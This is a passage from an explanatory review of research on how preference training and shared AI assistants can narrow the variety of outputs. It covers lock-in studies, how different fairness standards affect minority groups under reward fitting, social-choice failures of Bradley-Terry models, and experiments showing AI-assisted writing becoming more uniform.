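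The statistical evidence for this drift is modest. After accounting for the images that each image built on, those made later in a contest were only very slightly less novel and less complex. Images more steps away from the first one were slightly more complex but showed no clear change in novelty. These estimates may miss changes that build up from one image to the next. The researchers identified the common themes by inspecting a map of the images, not through a statistical test.

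If contests that began with different images did converge on the same themes, the starting image mattered less than influences common to all the contests. Youngblood and colleagues suggest that these include people's mental habits, the image models' training data and the website's norms. A contest can therefore lose variety without being path dependent. To measure the effect of the starting image, the website could run several separate contests from the same image and compare them with contests from other images.

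The study also found that an image one standard deviation more novel than average received about 4% more likes but about 1% fewer remixes. Greater complexity reduced remixes by about 7%. The researchers suggest that simple images may be easier to modify, but the contest rules also asked people to keep part of the original, which may have discouraged them from choosing unusual ones. The model explained only 9% of the variation in remixes, so the remix results are tentative.

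The outcome depends partly on which action a developer counts as a preference. Training on the most liked images would slightly favour novelty, while training on the most remixed ones would favour simpler and more familiar images.

### Has anyone shown lock-in in a deployed system?

A single history can't show that an early lead decided the outcome. Salganik and Watts give the example of a Harry Potter fan who insists that the books succeeded because they were what people wanted. To settle the argument, one would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication.

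The developer of a generator could do something similar by randomly assigning users to several copies of the model, giving the copies different starting mixes, and retraining each one only on its own users' picks. Lasting differences between the copies would indicate path dependence if they were larger than chance would produce. To test for lock-in, the developer could then temporarily boost the losing style and see whether it faded again. Showing all users the same set of pictures would reveal whether their tastes had changed or only the choices available to them.

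*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), the closest attempt so far to answer this question, argues that people treat a chatbot as an independent source even though it has learned from them, so they count their own opinions twice. In the paper's mathematical model, this can make a whole group settle on a false belief. With 100 users and one chatbot, this happens if the users and the chatbot each give the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight the other claims for it.

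They looked for signs of this feedback in WildChat, a year of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new model version replaced an old one.

Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of those losses were statistically significant.

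New versions also differ in many ways besides having newer human data, so the timing of the decline can't show that feedback caused it. The records cover only one history, so they can't show that a different start would have led to a different outcome. Qiu, He and colleagues call their findings early-stage evidence and ask for randomised experiments, which they say AI companies are well placed to run. None of this work shows lock-in in a deployed generator that trains on its users' picks.

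## Which groups lose when preferences are pooled?

Reasonable ideas of fairness lead to very different outputs, even with only two groups and two styles. Suppose 60% of an illustration generator's users rate watercolours 10 out of 10 and ink drawings 9. The other 40% make books for children with poor eyesight, who can hardly make out a watercolour, so they rate ink drawings 10 and watercolours 0. The reference model produces 80% watercolours.

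### Four ideas of fairness

- **Equal influence**, the symmetric influence of earlier sections, gives both groups the same say, whatever their size. If the system looks only at which style each group prefers and treats the styles alike, the result is an even split.
- **Proportional output** matches each style's share to the share of people who prefer it, which means 60% watercolours.
- **The best result for the worst-off group** is the mix that makes the lower of the two groups' average ratings as high as possible. With 9% watercolours, both groups average about 9.1, and any other mix leaves one of them lower.
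- **Equal accuracy** requires the reward model to predict both groups' choices equally well. A single model that doesn't know who is asking can do this only by giving both styles the same reward. Training then keeps the reference model's mix of 80% watercolours.

The table adds two comparisons: ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1, and the mix with the highest average rating across all users.

| Standard | Watercolours | Average rating, first group | Average rating, second group | Average rating, everyone |
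|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence | 50% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Proportional output | 60% | 9.6 | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Best for the worst-off | 9% | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Equal accuracy | 80% | 9.8 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 99.6% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Highest average rating | 0% | 9.0 | 10.0 | 9.4 |

Making the reward model equally accurate for both groups does little for the second group here, because it doesn't constrain the outputs. A reward model given each user's group could predict both groups' preferences perfectly, and the developer would still have to choose a mix of outputs.

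Helping the worst-off group requires knowing how satisfied people are, as well as which style they prefer and by how much. If the first group had rated watercolours 1 and ink drawings 0, its preference would be just as mild, but the best mix for the worst-off group would be 91% watercolours.

Equal influence can also apply to individuals instead of groups. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on whose preferences count, contrasts giving each person equal weight with weighting people by how much data they provide, which favours frequent users.

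*Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2023) argues that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it, and shows why common tests discourage this. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer one answer and a third prefer another. In head-to-head comparisons, a model that always gives the majority's answer beats a proportional model about 56% of the time. The paper proposes scoring a model on the probability it gave to the answer each annotator chose. A model that never gives the minority's answer then gets an infinitely bad score as soon as one annotator chooses that answer.

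### What comparisons leave out

If everyone in the example picks the style they like better, watercolours win 60/40. But for every hundred users, switching from ink to watercolour adds 60 points to the first group's total and subtracts 400 from the second group's. The comparisons don't record this difference in intensity.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms students who needed the information to see how they could afford college.

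Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank outputs by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. The fitted rewards generally do rank outputs correctly if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every output, apart from differences in the outputs' average benefit. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions about the grant differ far more than opinions about most advice.

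Inconsistent choices can provide some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer an option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with a one-point preference choose their favourite only 73% of the time, while people with a ten-point preference almost always do. In the illustration example, ink drawings would then win 56% of comparisons, even though fewer people prefer them.

The consistency of people's choices is a limited signal of how strongly they prefer something, because it can't exceed 100%. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1.6 points and 40% prefer B by 10. Each option wins almost exactly half the comparisons, although B is better by about three points on average. If A and B were swapped, the data would look the same, but A would be better by about three points.

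The missing information also matters for other goals, such as equality. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues in SIGecom Exchanges (2026), compares a response worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the people and 1 point to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell the two responses apart. The survey reports that two comparisons per person can be enough under certain assumptions, because they show which preferences go together in the same person.

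### Reward fitting as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when the reward model has no information about who made each choice, reward fitting ranks outputs by Borda count. Under this voting rule, an output's score is its average chance of beating another output.

If every output can have its own reward, the best fit matches each output's predicted average win rate to its average in the data. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the outputs by average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen outputs.

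The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that with more than two outputs, the Borda count can reject one that beats every other output head to head.

A near-copy of one option can make the majority's favorite lose. In the earlier example, three people ranked three drawings A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, so B won the Borda count although most people liked A best. Suppose C is a slightly worse copy of B. Without C, A would win three to two, so adding the copy makes B win even though everyone's preference between A and B stays the same.

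Language models produce many answers that differ only in wording, so the number of versions of an idea in the data may depend more on the model than on people's tastes. The SIGecom Exchanges survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The developer must then decide how to measure similarity, which determines what counts as a copy.

According to the same survey, groups with distinctive tastes may lose because the Borda count rewards outputs that do reasonably well against many alternatives. It can therefore rank a bland compromise above something that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count tends to give very strong likes and dislikes less weight than an average of people's benefits would.

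### When the reward model contradicts everyone

Pooling can also go against what everybody wants. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested reward fitting against two basic requirements for a voting rule:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one output to another, it gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the rewards follow it.

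Linear reward models score each output by adding up its features with fixed weights. Fitting these models with the Bradley-Terry method provably can violate both requirements, and so can a broad family of similar methods.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the first failure using an example with one annotator, three outputs and a limit on the size of the weights. The table uses numbers that fit this example. The annotator gives colour a weight of 0.1 and detail a weight of 1.

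| Drawing | Colour | Detail | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | −0.01 |

Drawing A differs from B and C by about a full unit of colour, so the best fit puts almost all of its limited weight on colour. It therefore ranks B above C, although the only annotator prefers C. With several annotators, disagreement can keep the weights small without an explicit limit, because when people disagree about a pair, a large reward gap fits some of their choices badly.

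Bradley-Terry fitting can fail to respect unanimous preferences because the reward model uses the same weights to score every output. Giving each output its own reward would fix this, but the model could not then score outputs that weren't in its training data, and developers need it to do that.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and certain small neural networks can still contradict unanimous preferences. For linear rewards, they restored Pareto optimality under idealised conditions by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions of difference between outputs, but the rewards could still contradict majority preferences.

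Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the outputs that a linear reward can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins.

These proofs show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Real annotators are rarely unanimous, and large reward models usually learn their features as well as their weights. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) tested their method on a real dataset that recorded each annotator's choices. It produced 16% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley-Terry model, so violations do occur outside specially constructed examples, at least with linear rewards.

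### How much benefit can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much benefit people can lose when a model learns only from comparisons. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any permitted model could provide to the average benefit the trained model provides. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the benefit they could have had.

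In their analysis, each output's benefit to a person lies between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule with decisiveness τ. If each person makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

(τ/2) × (1 + e^−τ) / (1 − e^−τ)

When τ is 5, people choose an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and the formula gives 2.53. This means that for some population, even the best method provides at most 1/2.53, or 39%, of the possible average benefit. This limit holds even with unlimited comparisons, so recruiting more annotators can't remove it.

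The training method still matters. The table gives the worst-case distortion when people choose very decisively.

| Method | No limit on moving away from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about τ | grows exponentially with τ, or has no upper limit |
| Nash learning from human feedback | about τ/2 | about τ/2 |

Nash learning looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, without using a single reward score. With one comparison per person, no other method can provide more average benefit in the worst case.

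Nash learning doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If 60% of choices favour watercolours over ink drawings, unrestricted Nash learning produces only watercolours, because they beat every mix that includes ink. Its performance bound concerns average benefit in the worst-case population, so a method can do well on that measure while giving one group nothing it wants.

### When the candidates hide what people want

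A group can also lose before anyone counts its choices, if the answers it can choose from don't include what it wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models.

#### The survey

The participants were nationally representative samples of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and each participant saw 20. For each prompt, participants chose among four answers in a local language. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

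The main analysis covered two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious beliefs to secular and rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

In every country, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. The models differed much less from one another. When they answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The models leaned less toward secular, self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in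 Hindi.

The 41% figure is rough. Each person's score averages only about 14 choices across both dimensions, whereas each model answered every prompt. Chance would therefore spread people's scores more widely than the models', even if their underlying variety were the same. A language model also judged which values the models' answers expressed, and it was right 80–91% of the time on answers with known labels.

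The models' lean away from traditional and survival-oriented answers is harder to attribute to chance. In 60–80% of cases, a model's set of four answers contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably fix this.

#### Why similar candidates teach nothing

Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that supports their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, religious users can only choose the clearest or kindest of them, so their choices may look like everyone else's.

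In the Bradley-Terry model, a user's choice between two answers depends only on the gap between their rewards. If neither answer mentions faith, the value a user places on faith adds nothing to either reward, so the choice carries no information about it that could be recovered later. A reward model trained on even a million such comparisons would not learn what religious users want, and religious and nonreligious users would wrongly appear to agree.

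#### Asking for dissimilar answers

The researchers' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They asked one model for four answers at once and told it to "represent diverse values", without naming any of the values they were measuring. Averaged across models, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

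They then tested whether this made preferences easier to learn. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other topics with 1,500 people, and prepared three sets of candidates:

- independent answers from Llama 3.3
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models
- answers that Llama 3.3 wrote together, with the instruction to be diverse

A language model simulated an annotator who always preferred one of the four values. The researchers used several methods to train two Llama models on its choices, and the simulated annotator then compared their answers with the original models'. With either set of independent answers, the trained models won only about half of the comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing. With the dissimilar answers, fine-tuned models won about 70–90%. One model that wrote its candidate answers together was much more useful than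 21 models that wrote theirs separately.

The experiment used simulated annotators with a single fixed value, so it shows that dissimilar candidates make a preference learnable, but not how to combine the preferences of groups that want different things. The candidates also reflect a model's idea of a traditional answer, which may differ from what traditional users would write.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions divide on the same question.

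### Does the reward model understand everyone equally well?

High average accuracy can hide large differences between users. Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) adapted measures of income inequality to this problem in *From Efficiency to Equity*, a study that a conference on AI and ethics published in 2025. They calculated a reward model's error for each person and then asked how unevenly the errors were distributed:

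- The **Gini coefficient** is here the average difference between two people's errors, divided by twice the average error.
- The **Kuznets ratio** divides the errors of the worst-served fifth of users by those of the best-served fifth.
- The **Atkinson index** has a setting that makes it more sensitive to one end of the distribution.

They also tracked the largest error for any user and connected this measure to John Rawls's principle of judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

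Their larger test used 1,000 people, chosen for their widely differing tastes. Each had rated the same 100 jokes, so missing data can't explain differences in error between them. With a standard method for putting the ratings on a common scale, the worst-served fifth had about 4.8 times the error of the best-served fifth. As training continued, the average error fell but inequality rose.

A different scaling method, Mehestan, reduced the ratio to 2.8 and the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10. But the reported average error more than tripled, and the largest gap between two users nearly tripled. Some of that increase may only reflect the different scale of the ratings.

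A relative measure of inequality can improve even when a model serves every user worse. If two users have error rates of 10% and 30%, the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the rates rise to 40% and 60%, the coefficient falls to 0.10. A developer therefore needs to report the error rates alongside any such index.

The second test used 22 people's comparisons of street views in Montreal. Accuracy differed by about seven percentage points between the best- and worst-served participants. This small gap is not impressive, because the model was only about 51% accurate overall. Participants who gave cautious scores near zero tended to get more accurate predictions, which suggests that the way people use a rating scale affects how accurately a model predicts their preferences.

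Unequal accuracy can also reinforce itself. The Stanford chapter gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that helps researchers review papers. A senior professor writes 800-word reviews, while an overworked postdoc with the same expertise writes 400 words. If the developer collects more data from people who write long reviews, the assistant learns the professor's style better. The professor then uses it more and provides still more data, while the postdoc stops using it.

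Many developers couldn't check for this with public data. Gowaikar and colleagues note that several widely used preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, don't record which person made each choice.

### Should every minority preference count?

One objection to proportional output is that some minority preferences are mistakes and others are harmful. It would reproduce careless choices along with real tastes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving more weight to strong preferences would also reward people who exaggerate.

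But pooling does not reliably filter out harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 25% for one trained on the pooled choices. A third model estimated a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. When the researchers scored answers by the low end of that range, the rate fell to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

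Disagreement can be a useful warning that averaging would hide. A developer can also ban harmful outputs with an explicit rule, which others can examine and criticise. A group's size is a poor guide to whether its wishes are harmful, as the Pell Grant example shows. Exaggeration is already a problem because the Borda count can reward annotators who misreport their preferences.

The second objection is that group labels hide variety within groups. On the everyday prompts in the Community Alignment survey, the two value dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, and people within each country differed widely. A chatbot adjusted to the average Brazilian would still suit many Brazilians badly.

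Developers can record each person's choices under an anonymous ID and look for groups in the choices themselves. The SIGecom Exchanges survey also describes a method that needs no groups and instead fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed disagreement. Demographic labels such as income are still useful for checking who is losing. Without them, the company in the Pell Grant example might never discover that its chatbot was failing low-income students.

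The third objection is that proportional output can leave users with mostly unwanted results. If 60% of people want watercolours and 40% want ink drawings, a proportional generator gives a randomly chosen user their preferred style 52% of the time, compared with 60% for a generator that makes only watercolours. If ten equally large groups each want a different style, a proportional generator gives everyone an unwanted picture nine times in ten.

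Arumugam and colleagues reply that people often choose from several outputs. A writer might generate a few dozen articles and keep the best, which is pointless if they are all alike. In a grid of four pictures, a style that makes up 40% of the output appears at least once 87% of the time, and one that makes up 10% appears 34% of the time. They also argue that if users instead had to describe their tastes in detailed prompts, this would require much of the effort that generative AI is supposed to save.

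A system that learns each user's taste could avoid the trade-off between groups, although the SIGecom Exchanges survey notes that this may narrow what people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalization also doesn't help when many people must share one output. For example, a publisher that prints a single edition of a picture book has to choose one style for every child who reads it.

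## Do people who use the same system produce more similar work?

Even a perfectly trained system can make people's work more alike, because explaining exactly what they want takes effort and the default is often good enough. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this trade-off mathematically. The system in the model has accurate information about the full range of users' tastes and no training errors, so the similarity comes from users' own reasonable choices rather than from faulty training or an amplified majority.

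### Why people settle for the default

Suppose many people are summarising the same report and differ only in the length they prefer. Preferred lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50. The system combines a user's instructions with what it knows about everyone:

draft length = w × length suggested by the instructions + (1 − w) × 200

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and rises with the precision of the instructions. A user who says nothing about length has a w of 0 and gets 200 words. Giving instructions takes an effort of λ × ½ ln(1/(1 − w)), where a higher λ means that explaining is harder. This effort grows without limit as w approaches 1, so nobody can give a perfect description. Each user chooses the w that minimises this effort plus the average squared error in the draft. Users can also write the summary themselves, which takes a fixed effort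 and gives them exactly what they want.

The table shows the best choice for five users if λ is 1 and the penalty for working alone is 1.2. Errors are in standard deviations, and the last column is the root-mean-square error.

| Preferred length | Best choice | Average result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | Accept the default | 200 words | 0 words |
| 240 words | Accept the default | 200 words | 40 words |
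| 250 words | Add information | 225 words | 35 words |
| 300 words | Add information | 278 words | 30 words |
| 350 words | Work without AI | 350 words | 0 words |

About 61% of users want a summary within 43 words of the average length, and they all accept the default of 200 words. Another 37% give instructions and get something between the average and what they wanted. The remaining 1.4% have such unusual tastes that it is easier to write the summary themselves. Work changes most for users at the edge of the first group, who want about 243 words. They accept a summary about 43 words shorter than that because the difference is still too small to make instructions worth the effort.

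Finished summaries therefore vary less than people's preferences do. In this example, the standard deviation is about 37 words for the summaries and 50 for the preferences. Castro and colleagues prove that the variance always falls if everyone uses the system, and that it falls further as explaining becomes harder.

The result depends partly on the system giving a single best guess. If it drew a random length from the range of people's preferences, users who gave no instructions would get varied drafts, though often ones they liked less. Castro and colleagues expect that this randomness would reduce the loss of variety but not remove it. The model also places every preference on one scale. This suits length better than style, because a watercolour and an ink drawing have no average that a system could offer everyone.

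### Neglecting unusual tastes or leaning to one side

The system in this example describes its users accurately, but a real one could be wrong in two ways. It could underestimate how much tastes vary, for example by assuming a standard deviation of 30 words when it is actually 50. Or it could be biased, with a default of 210 words when the average preference is 200.

Underestimating how much users' tastes vary mostly hurts people with unusual tastes. The system gives less weight to their instructions, so they must explain more to get the same result. People near the average gain little, because most of them already accepted the default. Castro and colleagues find that when everyone uses the system, average satisfaction can rise if training gives unusual tastes slightly more weight than their true share.

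A small lean hardly changes average satisfaction, because people who prefer longer summaries gain about as much as the others lose. But it changes what people produce. About 60% of users would accept the 210-word default, so their summaries would have the full lean, and users who give instructions would correct only part of it. A developer who monitors satisfaction could easily miss this change. The lean matters more when it concerns something other than length. Kellogg Insight's *The Big Trade-off at the Heart of Generative AI* (2023), an article about the model, gives the example of calling an event a "protest" or a "riot".

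### The homogenisation "death spiral"

Castro and colleagues then suppose that each new system learns people's tastes from the work produced with the previous one. Because that work varies less than people's tastes, the new system underestimates how much tastes vary and gives less weight to instructions. Some users then stop explaining what they want, and the next system's training data varies even less. Unlike in the curation loop described earlier, nobody selects the most popular outputs.

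Whether all outputs eventually become identical depends on how unusual the most unusual users are. If everyone uses the system and no preference is more than a certain distance from the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. This happens because even the most unusual user loses only a limited amount by accepting the default, while the effort needed to influence the system keeps growing until it exceeds that loss. If there is no limit to how unusual tastes can be, some users always find it worth explaining what they want, so the outputs never become completely identical in a finite number of rounds.

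A bell curve has no such limit, and whether its variance shrinks towards zero is an open question. Castro and colleagues believe that it does. Simulations can't settle the matter, because a computer has to cut off the extreme tastes, and collapse is certain once they are cut off. Kellogg Insight described the spiral in 2023 as a general result of retraining, but the later proofs hold only under certain conditions.

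The proofs of collapse also assume that nobody works without the system. If working alone takes a finite amount of effort, the variance stays above a positive minimum. In simulations, the variance rose and fell in cycles as people with unusual tastes stopped using the system, their own work made the next version more varied, and they came back. The spiral toward less variety would be more dangerous if these people lost the skill to work alone.

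The simulations also suggest that training data reflecting unusual tastes preserves more diversity than data reflecting average ones. When everyone used the system, adding work that reflected the most unusual 1% of tastes in each round kept the variance at 57% of its original level. Adding fifty times as much work from people near the average kept it at only 5%, because the system was already producing similar work.

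### What experiments have found

An early experiment found that using generative AI made individual stories more creative but reduced the diversity of the stories as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. About a third worked alone. Of the others, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea and the rest could ask for up to five. Of those offered ideas, 88% asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

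Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. The usefulness score included how publishable a story seemed. Writers who had done worst on an earlier creativity test gained the most, while those who had done best gained almost nothing.

The researchers also used embeddings to score each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These are small changes, equal to 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among people who worked alone. Writers couldn't adjust the request or discuss the idea with GPT-4, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a longer conversation, where people could move away from the first idea or hand over more of the writing.

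de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version, gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen AI-assisted piece would score as more similar to its group than an unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

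The effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the analysis also found a small effect outside the laboratory and signs that people's work stayed similar in later tasks without AI. Few studies tested either, so both findings are tentative. Most of the studies involved text, so music and other media are largely untested.

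AI can also change what people write about. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, another story-writing experiment, when the AI did more of the creative work, people drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, mystery and science fiction. Yet individual stories combined more genres, averaging 4.07 when the AI did the most and 3.45 when people wrote alone. Each story could therefore seem richer while the collection had fewer stories that only one person could have written.

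### Is preference training responsible?

Most of these studies gave everyone a model that had already been through preference training, so they can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of sharing one model. Padmakumar and He (2023) came closer to separating the two in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, where people wrote argumentative essays with the base model GPT-3, with the preference-trained InstructGPT, or without help.

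Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays significantly more similar, but writing with GPT-3 did not. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied as before, so the added similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed. With GPT-3, sharing a model was not enough on its own to produce a detectable effect, which makes sense because a shared model makes people's work alike only if it gives them similar suggestions.

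The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of pooled preferences. InstructGPT was also trained by imitation, which can reduce variety by itself. People may also rely more on a model that makes better suggestions. A cleaner experiment would give people versions of one model from before and after preference training, with the imitation stage held constant, and record how much of each suggestion they kept. It could also give each person in some groups a different model, although different models' answers are often similar too.

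### Has published writing become more alike?

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for the same effect outside experiments. Their study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, covers more than 880,000 texts. The largest part starts in January 2018 and tracks 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. For each month, the researchers measured how much writing complexity varied between texts.

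After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, this variation declined in all three collections. In the paper abstracts it was already declining, but it began to fall nearly three times as fast. The researchers also used a detection program to estimate the share of texts that AI had written. Changes in that share helped predict later changes in variation for the stories and abstracts, but not for the news articles.

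The decline is linked to AI in time, but this doesn't prove that AI caused it. The test for the Reddit stories is especially fragile because it used the previous 20 months of data to predict each month, and only two years of the data came after ChatGPT's release. The study found that texts had become more alike in complexity, which could happen even if the average stayed the same. Scimex's news summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), instead describes the result as a fall in the complexity of language.

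A controlled test gives better evidence of cause. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish them. Variation in complexity usually fell, by 21–50% in the cases where the change was statistically significant. The one notable exception was when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts and variation rose by 23%, although chance could explain that result. These models are now old. The texts mostly kept their meaning, so the test shows that polishing makes style, rather than ideas, more uniform.

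Polishing also moved texts in a particular direction, much like the lean in Castro and colleagues' model. The researchers trained programs to predict authors' traits from their original writing, then applied them to the polished versions. The predictions became less accurate and shifted towards older authors, men and Democrats. For example, a Republican's text was more likely to be mistaken for a Democrat's after polishing. The programs may misclassify polished prose because they were trained only on unpolished writing, so human readers might not make the same mistakes.

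Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. They examined this using personal statements from 372,793 applicants to American universities before and after language models became widely available. Karouzos and colleagues found the same pattern in Olmo 3's stories. A reader who judges variety by vocabulary could therefore miss that the ideas have become more alike.

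### What happens as more people adopt the same assistant?

A small trial can make an assistant look safer for diversity than it would be at full scale. Nguyen and colleagues measure a collection's diversity by the average difference between two pieces drawn at random. If a share x of people use the assistant, then

diversity = (1 − x)² × D_alone + x² × D_assisted + 2x(1 − x) × D_between

The three D terms are the average differences between two unassisted pieces, between two assisted pieces, and between an assisted and an unassisted piece. Suppose they are 1, 0.6 and 0.9. When the first 20% of people adopt the assistant, diversity falls from 1 to 0.95. When the last 20% adopt it, diversity falls from 0.71 to 0.60, which is more than twice as much. The later drop is larger because late adopters' pieces are mostly compared with other assisted pieces, which resemble one another, while early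 adopters' pieces are mostly compared with unassisted work.

Adoption can also increase diversity at first, if assisted pieces differ from unassisted ones more than unassisted pieces differ from each other. Several of the study's diversity curves peaked at partial adoption when people used an assistant that switched between models and personas.

To estimate the three terms, the researchers used eight story and hypothesis tasks and collected 50 pieces for each way of working on each task. As adoption of a single model rose, diversity generally fell while average quality improved.

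Diversity also depended on who wrote the final version. When the AI suggested ideas and people did the writing, full adoption made hypotheses more varied than those of people working alone, and stories only slightly less varied. Diversity was lower when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text.

Participants in the study did not choose whether to use the assistant. The researchers simulated each level of adoption by mixing assisted and unassisted pieces. Outside the study, people who choose to use an assistant may have different tastes from those who don't, and people who work without one may still imitate the AI-assisted work they read.

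### When an agent chooses for each person

Personalisation can protect the differences between people and reduce the instructions a user has to give, but it can also narrow what each person chooses. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, tested this with records of 1,000 American Facebook users from 2007–2012. They repeatedly showed GPT-4o two pages that a user already followed and asked it to pick one. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

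In a second study, 348 people each chose 10–15 items from separate lists of 150 films, books and podcasts. Agents then chose from the same lists. Personalised agents also had a summary of the person's past ChatGPT conversations. The table gives the agents' differences from the human baseline in standard deviations. Distinctiveness means choosing less popular items. Psychological range means the variety of personalities among a page's followers in the first study, and the average difference between the items' embeddings in the second.

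| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages: distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Facebook pages: range of topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Facebook pages: psychological range | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts: distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Films, books and podcasts: range of topics | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Films, books and podcasts: psychological range | +0.29 | −0.18 |

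In both studies, the personalised agent chose less popular items than the generic agent, but a narrower range for each person. Its choices were slightly more popular than the items people chose themselves in the first study and clearly less popular in the second.

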